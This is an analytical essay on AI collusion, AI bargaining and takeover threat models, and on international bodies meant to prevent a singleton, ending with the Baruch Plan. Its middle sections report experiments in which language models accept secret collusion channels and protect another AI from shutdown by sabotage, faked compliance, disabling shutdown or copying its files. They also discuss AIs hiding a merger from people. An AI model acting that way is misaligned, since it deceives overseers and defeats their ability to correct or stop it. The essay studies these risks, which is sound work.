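| CUPOD | 2 | 0 | −1 | 0 |

Two DUPOCs cooperate, which is surprising. Each will cooperate only if it first proves that the other will, and this seems to require an endless chain of proofs about proofs. When Critch and colleagues asked about 100 computer science students and academics what the two programs would do, around 95 per cent guessed that both would give up and defect.

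Löb's theorem, a result in mathematical logic, explains why two DUPOCs cooperate. *Parametric Bounded Löb's Theorem and Robust Cooperation of Bounded Agents* (2016) extended the theorem to proofs of limited length. The argument starts from a sentence that refers to itself: "If the programs can verify this sentence, they will cooperate." If they can verify it, they can also verify that both will cooperate. DUPOC cooperates whenever it verifies that, so the sentence is true. This reasoning is a fairly short proof of the sentence, so both programs can find it, and they cooperate. The same logic makes two CUPODs defect, although CUPOD looks like the more generous program.

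This changes how overseers would have to reward honesty. If the two AIs can't read each other, they already have a reason to report. But if both are DUPOCs, an AI that switched to reporting would make its partner report as well, so it would get 0 plus any bonus for reporting, compared with 2 for keeping quiet. The bonus would have to be more than 2 to get them to report.

Nobody can yet prove what a large language model will do, but partial knowledge may be enough for AI systems to cooperate with each other. In *Formalization, Transparency, and Collusion in Open-Source Game Theory*, Duclaux, Formenti and colleagues (2026) simulated populations of eight simple programs in which the more successful ones became more common. They varied transparency, meaning how much each program knew about its opponent, from 0 (nothing) to 1 (exactly which program it was). They also varied how confident a program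 had to be that it faced a suitable partner before it cooperated. When programs required 80 per cent confidence, every population ended in defection at a transparency of 0.47 and in full cooperation at 0.48. When they required 50 per cent, a transparency of 0.14 was enough, or 0.07 if the programs compared code rather than behaviour. When they required certainty, cooperation depended on complete transparency.

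Duclaux and colleagues conclude that how much AIs can find out about one another may matter. They used toy programs, so the exact thresholds mean little for real models. But if the pattern holds, anyone who relies on AIs to monitor other AIs faces a dilemma, because a good monitor has to know a great deal about the system it monitors.

### Merging into one agent

AIs with different goals could build a single successor that serves all of them. Suppose one AI wants to build as many telescopes as possible and another as many libraries. If they fought, the first would have a 60 per cent chance of winning, but the war would destroy 30 per cent of the world's resources. On average, the first could therefore expect 42 per cent of the original resources from a war and the second 28 per cent. Both would do better with a successor that spent 57 per cent of the resources on telescopes and 43 per cent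 on libraries.

The AIs would have to specify their successor's goal carefully. A successor that maximized a weighted sum of the two goals, with 0.57 on telescopes and 0.43 on libraries, might build only telescopes, because each unit of resources spent on them would add more to the sum. The AIs could avoid this by directly fixing the share of resources that goes to each goal.

If the two AIs together were strong enough to defeat everyone else, their successor would be a singleton formed by agreement, without any one AI having gained a decisive strategic advantage. The terms of their agreement would reflect what each party could gain by fighting. Humans who could no longer threaten anyone might therefore get nothing, unless one of the AIs cared about them.

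Center on Long-Term Risk's *A high-level model of AI bargaining* includes the specification of a jointly trained successor among the things that AIs might bargain over. It suggests that interpretability tools, which reveal how a model works internally, could let AIs verify each other's commitments. Such a merger could still fail in several ways:

- **Hidden loyalties.** One AI might secretly train the successor to favour its own goal. Unless the other could detect this, it would be risky to hand over its resources.
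- **Bluffing.** Each AI would get a larger share if it seemed stronger than it was. They could agree to open their records to each other first, but an AI that was bluffing would have reason to refuse.
- **Incompatible demands.** If both AIs irrevocably committed themselves to taking at least 65 per cent, no division could satisfy them, and they would fight even though both would lose by it. The Center on Long-Term Risk's model allows for commitments with a built-in provision for renegotiation, which could prevent this.
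- **Human control.** Training a successor takes a large amount of compute. As long as people control the data centres, the AIs would have to hide the project from them or persuade them to allow it.

Better interpretability would help AIs with the first of these problems, but it would also help people discover what the AIs were planning. Whether better interpretability makes a merger more likely depends on whether the AIs or the people have better tools.

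### What AI agents do in experiments

Today's AI agents can't prove theorems about each other's code, but researchers have tested whether they collude when they get the chance. In *Voluntary Collusion with Secret Tools in Competing LLM Agents*, Zeng and Rudzicz (2026) had language models play two four-player games. One was a card game that rewards bluffing. In the other, players compete for apples but must also clean a shared river to keep the apples growing. The researchers offered a player either a secret channel to one partner or secret strategic hints for the pair, and told it that this was unfair to the others. Ten of the twelve models accepted each offer at least 98 per cent of the time.

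Qwen2.5-72B and Claude Sonnet 4.5 were the two models that always refused. When Zeng and Rudzicz described the same tools neutrally, Qwen accepted the channel 58 per cent of the time and the hints 90 per cent, while Claude accepted the channel every time and the hints 49 per cent of the time. Newer models such as GPT-5.6 Sol and Claude Sonnet 5 also accepted under neutral wording. Training a model to recognise the word "unfair" may therefore do little to help it recognise an unfair advantage described in other terms.

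One honest model could sometimes prevent an alliance. GPT-4.1 accepted the hints every time, but it chose Claude as its partner in 97 per cent of cases and Claude refused, so only 3 per cent of its attempts led to an alliance. In tests with four small models, partners that did form an alliance worked together against the other players and gained a lasting lead. But these are competitive games, and a model that takes an unfair advantage over other players might not help another AI deceive its overseers.

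Nakamura, Kumar and colleagues (2026), in *Colosseum*, studied agents that were supposed to work together on tasks such as scheduling meetings or transferring hospital patients. They gave two of the agents a private channel but did not tell them to collude, and tested 19 models this way. With 11 models, the pair gained an advantage over the other agents compared with runs without the channel, but the messages looked clearly more collusive with only two. When the researchers told the pair to maximise its own reward, both numbers rose to 15.

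The result without instructions is weaker than it sounds. If the channel made no difference, random variation would still produce a gain in about half of the models, and in 11 or more of the 19 about a third of the time. The private channel also gave the pair more chance to plan, so some of the advantage may have come from ordinary coordination. One typical message proposed dividing up tasks to avoid duplicating work. Nakamura and colleagues also found "collusion on paper", in which agents planned to collude but then often acted normally. An overseer who reads only the messages would therefore suspect some agents that never act on their plans, and would miss others that gain an advantage without mentioning it.

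*Peer-Preservation in Frontier Models* tests a direct conflict between another AI and the user. Researchers gave eight models an ordinary task that could lead people to shut down another AI, and told the models about their past dealings with it. All eight sometimes protected the other AI without being asked, by introducing errors, disabling the shutdown process, pretending to comply or copying its files to another server. The rate of protection reached 99 per cent in some conditions. It was higher when the other AI had been cooperative, but the models sometimes protected uncooperative ones too.

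Fortune (2026) quotes the researchers' view that the models may have a general aversion to harming others, "or perhaps something resembling AI solidarity". A later replication supports the first explanation. The four models it tested protected a human employee who faced dismissal about as often as they protected another AI. The models may therefore have no special loyalty to AIs, but they are still unreliable monitors if they won't report a failing AI.

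Agents have also coordinated outside such experiments. METR's *Brief independent investigation of agents’ behavior, reasoning and collaboration* (2026) found that agents in the July 2026 incident involving OpenAI and Hugging Face coordinated in ways that were not part of their assigned task.

### Could humans offer AIs a better deal?

An AI with goals of its own might prefer humans as partners, particularly if other AIs are stronger than it is. Once the AIs had overthrown humanity, no court could make the strongest share. Suppose the stronger AIs promise a weak AI 5 per cent of the world's resources, but it thinks they are only 40 per cent likely to keep their word. The expected value of that promise is 2 per cent of the world's resources. If humans offered 3 per cent, the weak AI would do better to side with them as long as it thought they were more than two-thirds likely to keep their promise.

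At present, an AI has little reason to expect payment, because its owner can retrain it or shut it down and keeps whatever it earns. The legal scholar Peter Salib and Simon Goldstein, who also co-wrote *The Polarity Problem*, want to change this. In *AI Rights for Human Safety* (2026), they argue that AGIs will by default pursue goals that people don't want, which puts AGIs and humans in strategic competition. Each side's best strategy is then to destroy or permanently disempower the other, even though the conflict would be very damaging.

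Suppose, for illustration, that humans and an AI each get 4 if they leave each other alone. A side that attacks alone gets 6 and leaves the other with 0, and if both attack, each gets 1. This is a prisoner's dilemma, so both attack. Now suppose they can also trade, which is worth 0.5 a year to each. After more than four years of peace, each has gained over 2 from trade, which is more than the extra 2 it could have gained by attacking a peaceful partner, so the game has become a stag hunt.

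Trade requires some assurance that the other side will deliver. *AI Rights for Human Safety* therefore proposes giving AIs the rights to make contracts, own property and sue for harm, which companies already have. An AI could then keep what it earned and sue a customer who didn't pay. Humans and AIs could start with small exchanges and risk more as they learned to trust each other. They would not need to share any values, so this might work even if alignment failed.

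Property rights could also help an AI become a singleton, because it could save its earnings and buy more compute. The rights would therefore need limits on concentration, which an AI might regard as a breach of the bargain.

### Why either side might break its promise

Goldstein (2025) examines the dangers to such a bargain in *Will AI and Humanity Go to War?*. He uses a model from political science in which war is wasteful, so two rational sides should be able to find a division that both prefer to fighting, but they may fail if they disagree about each side's chance of winning. Suppose they are dividing something worth 100, and each side would lose 10 by going to war. If humans think they have a 90 per cent chance of winning, they will want at least 80. If the AI thinks it has a 50 per cent chance, it will want at least 40, so no division of 100 can satisfy both. Goldstein expects such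 disagreements because people find it hard to measure what an AI can do and understand how it works, and because AIs and humans analyse information differently.

Even if both sides agree on their chances of winning a war, they may be unable to make a credible promise. Suppose humans would win 80 per cent of the time today but only 20 per cent in five years, because the AI is improving. A war now is worth 70 to humans. If they wait, the AI will be able to demand at least 70 for itself, leaving them with 30 at most. Both sides would prefer a deal that gave humans a permanent share of 75, since the AI's 25 is more than the 10 it could expect from a war today. But nobody could make the AI keep that promise once it was stronger, so humans would have a reason to attack early. This problem gets worse the faster the AI improves.

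Humans also have trouble making promises that an AI can rely on. Suppose they offer the AI 25 if it stays in a secure data centre and gives up any chance of escape. Once it has done so, they no longer need to pay. A legislature can repeal the AI's rights, and a developer can retrain the AI until it no longer wants what people promised it. An AI that foresees this might resist while it still can.

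Contracts between people depend on a state that is stronger than either party. An AI can rely fairly well on human courts as long as governments respect them, but those courts can't restrain an AI that could defeat the government. Legal rights are therefore most useful while AIs are too weak to take over but capable enough for their cooperation to matter.

### Paying AIs to be honest

A developer could use that period to make a narrower deal with a single AI. In describing its model, the Center on Long-Term Risk mentions paying AIs for their labour or for a commitment not to sabotage work on alignment. A developer could also pay an AI for admitting to goals the developer didn't intend, or for reporting other AIs.

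Suppose an AI thinks it has a 5 per cent chance of taking over the world, which it values at 1,000, and that it will get nothing if it fails. Trying is worth 50 to it. If it were certain that the developer would keep its promises, it would accept any offer worth more than 50 to confess and cooperate. If it thought the developer had only a 50 per cent chance of keeping them, the offer would have to exceed 100. If a later model had a 50 per cent chance of taking over, even a fully trusted developer would have to offer more than 500. A developer can therefore offer less while its AIs are weak, and less still if it has a reputation for keeping promises.

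The developer would also have to avoid rewarding false confessions, which it could do by paying only for information its researchers could check, such as a hidden flaw in a monitoring system. Because the developer might soon replace the model, the payment would have to go towards something the AI valued besides its own survival. An independent trustee could hold the money so that the developer couldn't take it back.

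Such offers might also divide colluding AIs. Each would have to consider that another could confess first, unless they could predict one another's behavior well enough to rule that out.

### Does comparative advantage protect humans?

All of these bargains assume that people will have something to offer. Economists have a well-known reason to think they will. Even if AIs were better than people at everything, both could gain if each specialised in what it gave up least to produce. *Gaming the Future*, whose AI chapter proposed a civilisation based on voluntary trade, makes this argument. Suppose that one AI and one person can produce the following in an hour:

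| | Software | Food |
|---|---|---|
| AI | 1,000 units | 100 kg |
| Person | 1 unit | 2 kg |

For each kilogram of food it grows, the AI gives up 10 units of software, while the person gives up only half a unit. If they trade at 5 units per kilogram, the person can grow 2 kg in an hour and exchange it for 10 units of software, ten times what they could have written in that hour. The AI gives the person 10 units, but growing the 2 kg itself would have meant writing 20 fewer. Both gain, although the AI is 50 times better at growing food.

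The calculation is correct, but it leaves out how cheaply people can copy an AI. Suppose running another copy costs 1 dollar an hour, and the copy does as much farm work as 50 people. No employer would pay a person more than 2 cents an hour. Someone who worked ten hours would earn 20 cents, which is better than earning nothing, so the theory of comparative advantage holds. But if a day's food cost 2 dollars, that person would starve. AI might make food much cheaper, but growing food requires land and energy, and AIs might use both for other purposes.

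The theory also assumes that the stronger party trades for what it wants. In Thompson's model, that depends on whether people can punish theft. Suppose a farm is worth 100 to an AI and its owner would sell it for 60. The AI would gain 40 by buying the farm, but 90 if it could seize it at a cost of 10.

In an online discussion of *Gaming the Future*, one reader compared humans living alongside a superintelligence to orangutans living alongside humans. Orangutans specialise in things that people are bad at, such as living in treetops, but they contribute almost nothing to the human economy. People have grown richer through voluntary exchange with each other while clearing the forests where orangutans live. The reader added that people who did trade with a superintelligence might agree to deals that were bad for them, because humans make predictable mistakes. Protecting them would require an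 AI that understood what was good for people, and building one would mean solving much of the alignment problem that voluntary trade was supposed to avoid.

The book replies that people mistreat animals because no system of voluntary exchange has ever included them, whereas humans can set up such a system before AIs become powerful. This difference matters because humans will start out owning all the world's land, factories and chips, while orangutans never owned the forest in any sense that people recognised. Humans might live off what they own even if nobody needs their work. If people kept a tenth of an economy that had grown twentyfold, they would have twice as much as the whole world has today.

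Humans would keep their property only if powerful AIs respected it. AIs that traded with one another would need property rules of their own, and an AI that let others rob humans might see a risk that it would be robbed next. But the rules could just as easily protect only those strong enough to retaliate, much as people have had property laws for thousands of years without extending them to orangutans.

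## Would a body able to prevent a singleton be one itself?

Rules that protect the weak need somebody to enforce them. If an international body were strong enough to stop every state, company and AI that tried to dominate the world, there might be nobody left who could stop it, in which case the body would itself be a singleton.

Whether a body able to prevent a singleton would be one itself depends on whether it has the two powers Bostrom attributes to a singleton: unchallengeable supremacy, and control over matters such as taxes and territory. Suppose a treaty creates a body whose only job is to stop anyone from gaining a decisive strategic advantage. It would have something close to the first power, because its job would include stopping anyone who tried to overthrow it in order to rule. It would lack the second, because states would keep control of taxes, borders and almost everything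 else.

But both powers depend on what the body is able to do, so the wording of the treaty doesn't settle whether it is a singleton. A body that could defeat any army could also collect taxes, even if its charter forbade it. A body enforcing a narrow ban falls short of a singleton only if it could not exceed its mandate, which means that somebody else must be able to stop it.

### A rule that enforces itself

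The ban might not need a body to enforce it. Bostrom imagined a moral code that tells its followers to favor one another. Once enough agents follow it and can monitor one another well enough, the rest do better by joining, so the code spreads to everyone.

Suppose a state would gain 10 units of benefit from preferential treatment by the whole world, and would lose 3 by following the code. If 20 per cent of the world follows the code, the preferential treatment is worth only 2, so the state stays out. Above 30 per cent, it gains by joining, but it would gain more by pretending to follow the code. If followers catch half of all cheats, honesty is the better choice only once 60 per cent of the world follows the code. If they catch fewer than 30 per cent, cheating is better even when everyone else is honest.

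A rule against dominance could spread in the same way, if states refused to trade with violators and helped to stop them. Bostrom counts a code as a singleton only if it is prescriptive enough to produce coordinated, goal-directed behaviour across world society. A rule that forbids only dominance and otherwise leaves states free to pursue conflicting aims seems to fall short of that. It would also solve only one global coordination problem, whereas Bostrom thinks all singletons can solve such problems in general. A code that also determined how fast states could grow and what they could build would be much closer to a singleton, even with no ruler. The AIs in Plan A would also be much closer to one if they always acted together on the use of force.

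### Four designs

*Multinational AGI Consortium (MAGIC)* (Hausenloy, Miotti and Dennis, 2023) proposes the most centralised design, a single secure facility that would be the only place in the world allowed to train AI above a compute threshold. The paper suggests a threshold of 10^24 operations.

Other designs borrow from existing organisations. CERN is a European physics laboratory whose member states share equipment that few could afford alone. Intelsat built the first global satellite communications network, and is the model for Intelsat for AGI, a proposal in Forethought's *What an international project to develop AGI should look like* (2026). The Multi-Sovereign AI Deterrence Strategy, also from 2026, would create an international body to control compute and give states their own means of shutting it down.

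| Design | Who controls the compute | Who can veto | Who can leave | Safeguards against capture |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| MAGIC | The consortium above the threshold, others below it | No rules given | No rules given, but states that break the ban face export controls | None given |
| A CERN for AI | The laboratory controls its own, and members keep theirs | No single member | Any member | Members can stop paying and continue their own projects |
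| Intelsat for AGI | The project, with half the compute in the United States and half in other founding countries | The United States, or any four of the nine founders on major decisions | No procedure given | Kill switches, and models split into encrypted parts |
| Multi-Sovereign AI Deterrence Strategy | An international body controls most frontier compute | A large minority of members can halt development | A state that kept its own frontier compute would face shutdown or attack | Off-switches, and missile strikes as a last resort |

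At first, MAGIC would be far from a singleton, because it would depend on its members for chips, electricity and a site, and to enforce the ban on everyone else. That could change once it built AGI, because the ban would have kept others from building anything comparable. *Taking control* (2023) says MAGIC would allow democratic oversight, but Hausenloy and colleagues do not explain how members would vote or what they could do if the staff stopped obeying them. Some research would also be too dangerous to share even with member states, so they would have to control an organisation whose most important work they might not be allowed to see.

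Forethought's *AGI and World Government* (2026) describes how such a project could become a world government without anyone planning it. The project's board would decide which values its AI followed and have the final say over later changes. After a large enough intelligence explosion, the board might be able to disarm every military power and prevent anyone from building a rival system, and it would then give power back only if it chose to.

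Forethought thinks a private company is the least likely to become a singleton, because its government could seize it first. A single country's project would face threats from other countries. A multinational project would have fewer powerful opponents and might include the whole chip supply chain. Each state that joined the proposed Multinational AGI Consortium (MAGIC) would therefore help oversee it, but would also leave one fewer state likely to oppose it.

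Each member of CERN has one vote in its council, and members can leave, as Spain did in 1969 before rejoining in 1983. This arrangement works partly because CERN doesn't need to stop anyone else from building a particle collider, and because a collider gives its owner no power over other countries. A CERN for AI that only pooled money and talent would be unlikely to become a singleton, but it couldn't prevent one, since companies and states outside it could carry on developing AI. If its members also banned outside projects, it would become much more like MAGIC.

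Voting is also harder to arrange when the project might rule the world. Forethought points out that one vote per country would give people in about 100 smaller countries at least 100 times as much voting power each as people in the United States. If votes were proportional to population, a country might be able to gain votes after AGI by creating digital citizens and copying them. Forethought therefore prefers fixed votes that give larger countries more weight.

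The original Intelsat is a rare case of a leading power giving up control of an important technology on a schedule. According to Forethought's *Intelsat as a Model for International AGI Governance* (2025), the United States began in 1964 with 60.1 per cent of the votes and a guarantee that it would keep more than half. Important decisions needed another 12.5 per cent, so the United States had to win some European support. In return for these terms, it promised to renegotiate. The permanent agreements, which took effect in 1973, capped the American share at 40 per cent and took management away from the American company that had run the system. Competition from regional satellites and fibre-optic cables later ended Intelsat's near-monopoly, and it became a private company in 2001.

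A leader in AGI might not have the reasons the United States had to keep its promise. The United States expected its technological lead to shrink, and it needed other countries to host ground stations and agree on radio frequencies. A leader in AGI might need other countries less every year. Forethought acknowledges that the United States would be less willing to trade away later influence if it expected to become more dominant.

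Intelsat for AGI would give the United States 52 per cent of the equity and eight other founding countries 15 per cent between them. Another 10 per cent would go to countries that agreed to stop training frontier models, and the remaining 23 per cent would be for sale. Votes would be proportional to equity, so the United States could make ordinary decisions alone. Major decisions, such as which values the AI follows and when to release it, would need two-thirds of the votes and the agreement of two-thirds of the founders.

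This check may be weaker than it looks. Companies could buy shares but would have no votes. If they bought the whole 23 per cent and only the other shares counted, the United States would hold 52 of the 77 votes (67.5 per cent), just over two-thirds. The only remaining restraint would be the need to persuade five other founders, and the draft treaty published with the proposal omits that condition. The United States could also block any vote to enforce the rules against itself.

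The physical safeguards therefore matter more than the votes. The leaders of every founding country would have access to kill switches in the data centres, and two-thirds of the founders would have to agree before anyone could reassemble an encrypted model. These measures might well stop a sudden American takeover. But a model must be decrypted to run, and a government whose soldiers controlled the building would have time to look for a way around the switches.

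Two of the treaty's numbers also look too generous. It requires permission only for training runs above 10^27 operations, but Kaplan reported that some frontier models of 2026 took fewer than 10^26. Rivals could therefore build frontier models outside the project until it lowered the limit. The members would also have up to five years after AGI to agree on permanent arrangements. In the growth model's worked example, a tenfold speed-up takes only 17 months, so by the fifth year there might be no one left with the power to insist on new terms.

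The Multi-Sovereign AI Deterrence Strategy is the design most concerned with the danger of capture. An International Organization Controlling Compute Resources would gather most frontier compute at a few remote sites and develop AI there. Members could switch the compute off if enough of them agreed, and the suggested threshold is around 30 per cent. States with the means could also attack the data centres on their own, which extends deterrence by sabotage to the regulator itself.

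A simple calculation shows the appeal of a threshold near 30 per cent. Suppose there are 20 members with equal votes. If someone has really captured the body, each member has a 50 per cent chance of voting to shut it down. In a false alarm, each has a 10 per cent chance. If they decide independently, the results are as follows:

| Members needed to shut it down | Chance of stopping a captured body | Chance of a shutdown in a false alarm |
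|---|---|---|
| 1 | almost 100% | 88% |
| 6 (30 per cent) | 98% | 1% |
| 11 (a majority) | 41% | almost 0% |
| 14 (two-thirds) | 6% | almost 0% |

In practice, allies would often vote together, and whoever captured the body could use its AI to deceive or bribe many governments at once. Six allied states could also threaten to switch off the world's best AI unless they got what they wanted.

States could launch missiles at the body's data centres without a vote, but only a few would be able to, and perhaps not for long. The body would be responsible for using its AI to develop better defences. Good enough defences against missiles and hackers would also protect its data centres from its members, which could remove the last check on the body. The strategy proposes sharing the technology with every member, but this would not solve the problem, because the country hosting the data centres could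 use it to defend them.

The strategy also leaves states little room to withdraw, with good reason, since North Korea left the Nuclear Non-Proliferation Treaty and then tested nuclear weapons. But an organisation that no state can safely leave begins to resemble a government. *The Time of Perils and a World System of Governance* (Jebari and Adler, 2025) summarises the political scientist Alexander Wendt's argument that looser arrangements are not enough as long as states can opt out. Wendt expects the process to end in a world state, probably within about 200 years.

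### Can a constitution solve the problem?

People faced this difficulty long before AI. *Gaming the Future* cites James Madison, one of the designers of the United States Constitution, who wrote that those designing a government must first enable it to control the governed and then "oblige it to control itself". Madison did not expect officials to be angels. The book suggests that he saw large institutions as something like superintelligences, and was terrified of what they might do if their goals differed from those of the people they ruled.

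The political scientist Daniel Deudney extends this tradition to the whole world in work that includes *Bounding Superpowers* (2024), written with Singh. In *Bounding Power*, he argues that security requires avoiding both anarchy and hierarchy, because nobody can restrain the strong under anarchy or the ruler under an extreme hierarchy. New technology has enlarged the area in which people have to avoid both, and he thinks nuclear weapons have made a world government based on mutual restraint necessary.

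This differs from the world state that some people demanded after 1945. James Burnham argued in 1947 that nuclear weapons would either destroy civilisation or lead to a world empire with a monopoly on them. As Jebari and Adler explain, Deudney would instead place the weapons in control systems that work only when several separate authorities agree. States would depend on the arrangement for their security without merging into a single state.

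A similar system for AI might give different authorities control of the chips, the model files and the off-switches. As with AI monitors, this separation would protect people much less if all the authorities relied on the same AI model.

Vetoes make it hard for the body to start a dangerous project, but they also make it slow to stop somebody else's. Requiring many approvals to build a powerful AI and few to halt one works inside the body's own data centres. Outside them, halting a project may mean bombing another country, and members should fear a body with the power to do that on a few votes.

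**Limited mandates** tend to grow as the technology changes. Hausenloy and colleagues would lower MAGIC's threshold as algorithms improve, and the Multi-Sovereign AI Deterrence Strategy would extend its body's exclusive rights for the same reason. A single H100 chip would take about 80 years to reach a threshold of 10^24 training operations. If software kept improving at its recent pace, within five years the threshold would have to fall to a level that one chip could reach in about three days. That pace may not last, but a body that began by monitoring a few very large data centres could end up monitoring nearly everyone who owned an advanced chip.

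An expiry date on the mandate would force members to reconsider the body's powers. But a body that can ignore its members can also ignore the date, so the mandate has to expire while the members are still stronger than the body. An expiry date also tells everyone when the ban might end, and some states would use the time to prepare for a race.

### Too strong or too weak?

One criticism is that the body would become the tyranny it was created to prevent. It would have inspectors in every country, a monopoly on the most advanced AI and a permanent emergency to justify both. Jebari and Adler regard a voluntary union of states and a centralised world state as quite similar for reducing extinction risk, because either could prevent wars and arms races. But the two differ greatly if the rulers turn out to be bad, because only the union leaves anyone with the means to resist.

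The opposite criticism is that a body too weak to be a tyrant could not stop a superpower. Deudney's separated authorities could do little if the strongest state refused to take part. States that distrust the United States might also see shared restraint as disguised American dominance, particularly if the United States had a majority of the votes.

A badly designed body could deserve both criticisms. It might be strong enough to punish a small country for an illegal data centre but powerless against the United States or China.

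A body can avoid both criticisms if it relies mainly on the strength of other states. Suppose the strongest state has 30 per cent of the world's military power, the other states together have 65 per cent, and the body has 5 per cent. If the other states support it, the body can oppose a bid for dominance with 70 per cent. If it tried to rule all the states, it would have 5 per cent against their 95. It can therefore prevent a singleton without being one, provided that the other states are willing to act and its own share stays small.

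If the body developed AGI, it would put the second condition at risk, because its 5 per cent might come to far outweigh everyone else's 95. An agency that only inspected data centres and controlled the supply of chips would therefore be much less likely to become a singleton than one that also built the most powerful AI. But inspectors who never work on frontier AI may not recognise a dangerous project.

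### The Baruch Plan

In 1946, the United States proposed an international body that would both police atomic energy and lead the world in developing it. Atomic Archive's *The Baruch Plan* (1946) reproduces the financier Bernard Baruch's speech presenting the plan to the United Nations Atomic Energy Commission on 14 June. The International Atomic Development Authority would own or manage every atomic activity that could threaten world security, license and inspect the rest, and have the sole right to research atomic explosives. Baruch wanted it to do research because he believed only the best-informed agency could tell dangerous work from harmless work.

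A monopoly would also simplify inspection. If only the Authority could lawfully run a dangerous plant, finding anyone else's would prove a violation. The Authority would spread its plants and stockpiles around the world, but a host country could then seize a plant on its territory. Baruch thought this might let it build a bomb in 12 months or less, while a country starting from nothing would need several years. Intelsat for AGI would have the same weakness, because a host that seized its data centres would not have to build its own.

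The dispute was about the veto and who would disarm first. According to Los Alamos National Laboratory, an earlier American plan, the Acheson–Lilienthal report, had relied on openness and cooperation rather than immediate punishment. Baruch added swift penalties and insisted that no great power could use its UN Security Council veto to protect a violator. Time reported that the speech drew warm applause, but that delegates privately called the veto clause "unrealistic".

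Under Baruch's plan, the United States would stop making bombs and dispose of its existing ones only once the system of control was working. Five days after Baruch's speech, the Soviet delegate Andrei Gromyko proposed an agreement to ban atomic weapons and destroy existing stocks, as Smith (1946) reported in an American diplomatic telegram. Each side wanted the other to take the first big risk. Baruch's plan required the Soviet Union to open its territory to inspectors while the United States still had the bomb, and Gromyko's required the United States to give up the bomb before it knew whether inspections worked.

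Soviet officials also made the argument about tyranny. In August 1947, Gromyko called the detailed proposals a threat to national sovereignty, according to the Greymouth Evening Star's *Russia Rejects Atomic Energy Control Plan* (1947). An official report held by the National Library of New Zealand records that the Soviet diplomat Andrei Vyshinsky warned that the control body could "paralyse the development of many countries". The objection was self-interested but had some force. A body that owned every nuclear plant could have decided which countries got nuclear power, and the Soviet Union could expect to lose most votes.

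A US government history published by OSTI says that the Soviet Union abstained when the commission voted on 31 December 1946, and that the plan had effectively failed by early 1947. The Soviet Union tested its own bomb in 1949. Signore Galilei's *The failed plan to centralize the world's nukes* (2026) recounts that the commission dissolved in 1952, and that in 1957 the much weaker International Atomic Energy Agency began to apply partial measures against the spread of nuclear weapons. The essay suggests that partial, targeted enforcement may be far more feasible than one powerful monopoly.

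Better drafting might not have saved the Baruch Plan. Documents from Stalin's papers indicate that he and his foreign minister did not necessarily think an agreement was possible or even desirable, according to the Digital Archive's *Baruch Plan for International Control of Atomic Energy*. Support elsewhere may not have been very firm either. Zaidi and Dafoe (2021), in *International Control of Powerful Technology*, conclude that radical schemes can win broad support when a technology threatens human existence, but that this support can be "tenuous and cynical". The Authority was never created, so nobody learned whether it would have abused its power.

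The history is more informative about whether rivals would agree to create such a body. China today would have much the same reasons to refuse Intelsat for AGI as the Soviet Union had to refuse the Baruch Plan. It would have to stop its own frontier training and accept oversight, while the leading country kept its advantage and a majority of the votes. China might still accept if it feared losing control of AI more than it feared American dominance, a consideration with no close equivalent in 1946.

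Partial measures are easier to agree on, but they may protect less well against AI than against nuclear weapons. Several countries acquired the bomb despite the International Atomic Energy Agency, and none of them came to rule the world, because other countries could still retaliate. If a single hidden AI project could gain a decisive advantage, there might be no chance to recover from even one failure of enforcement.
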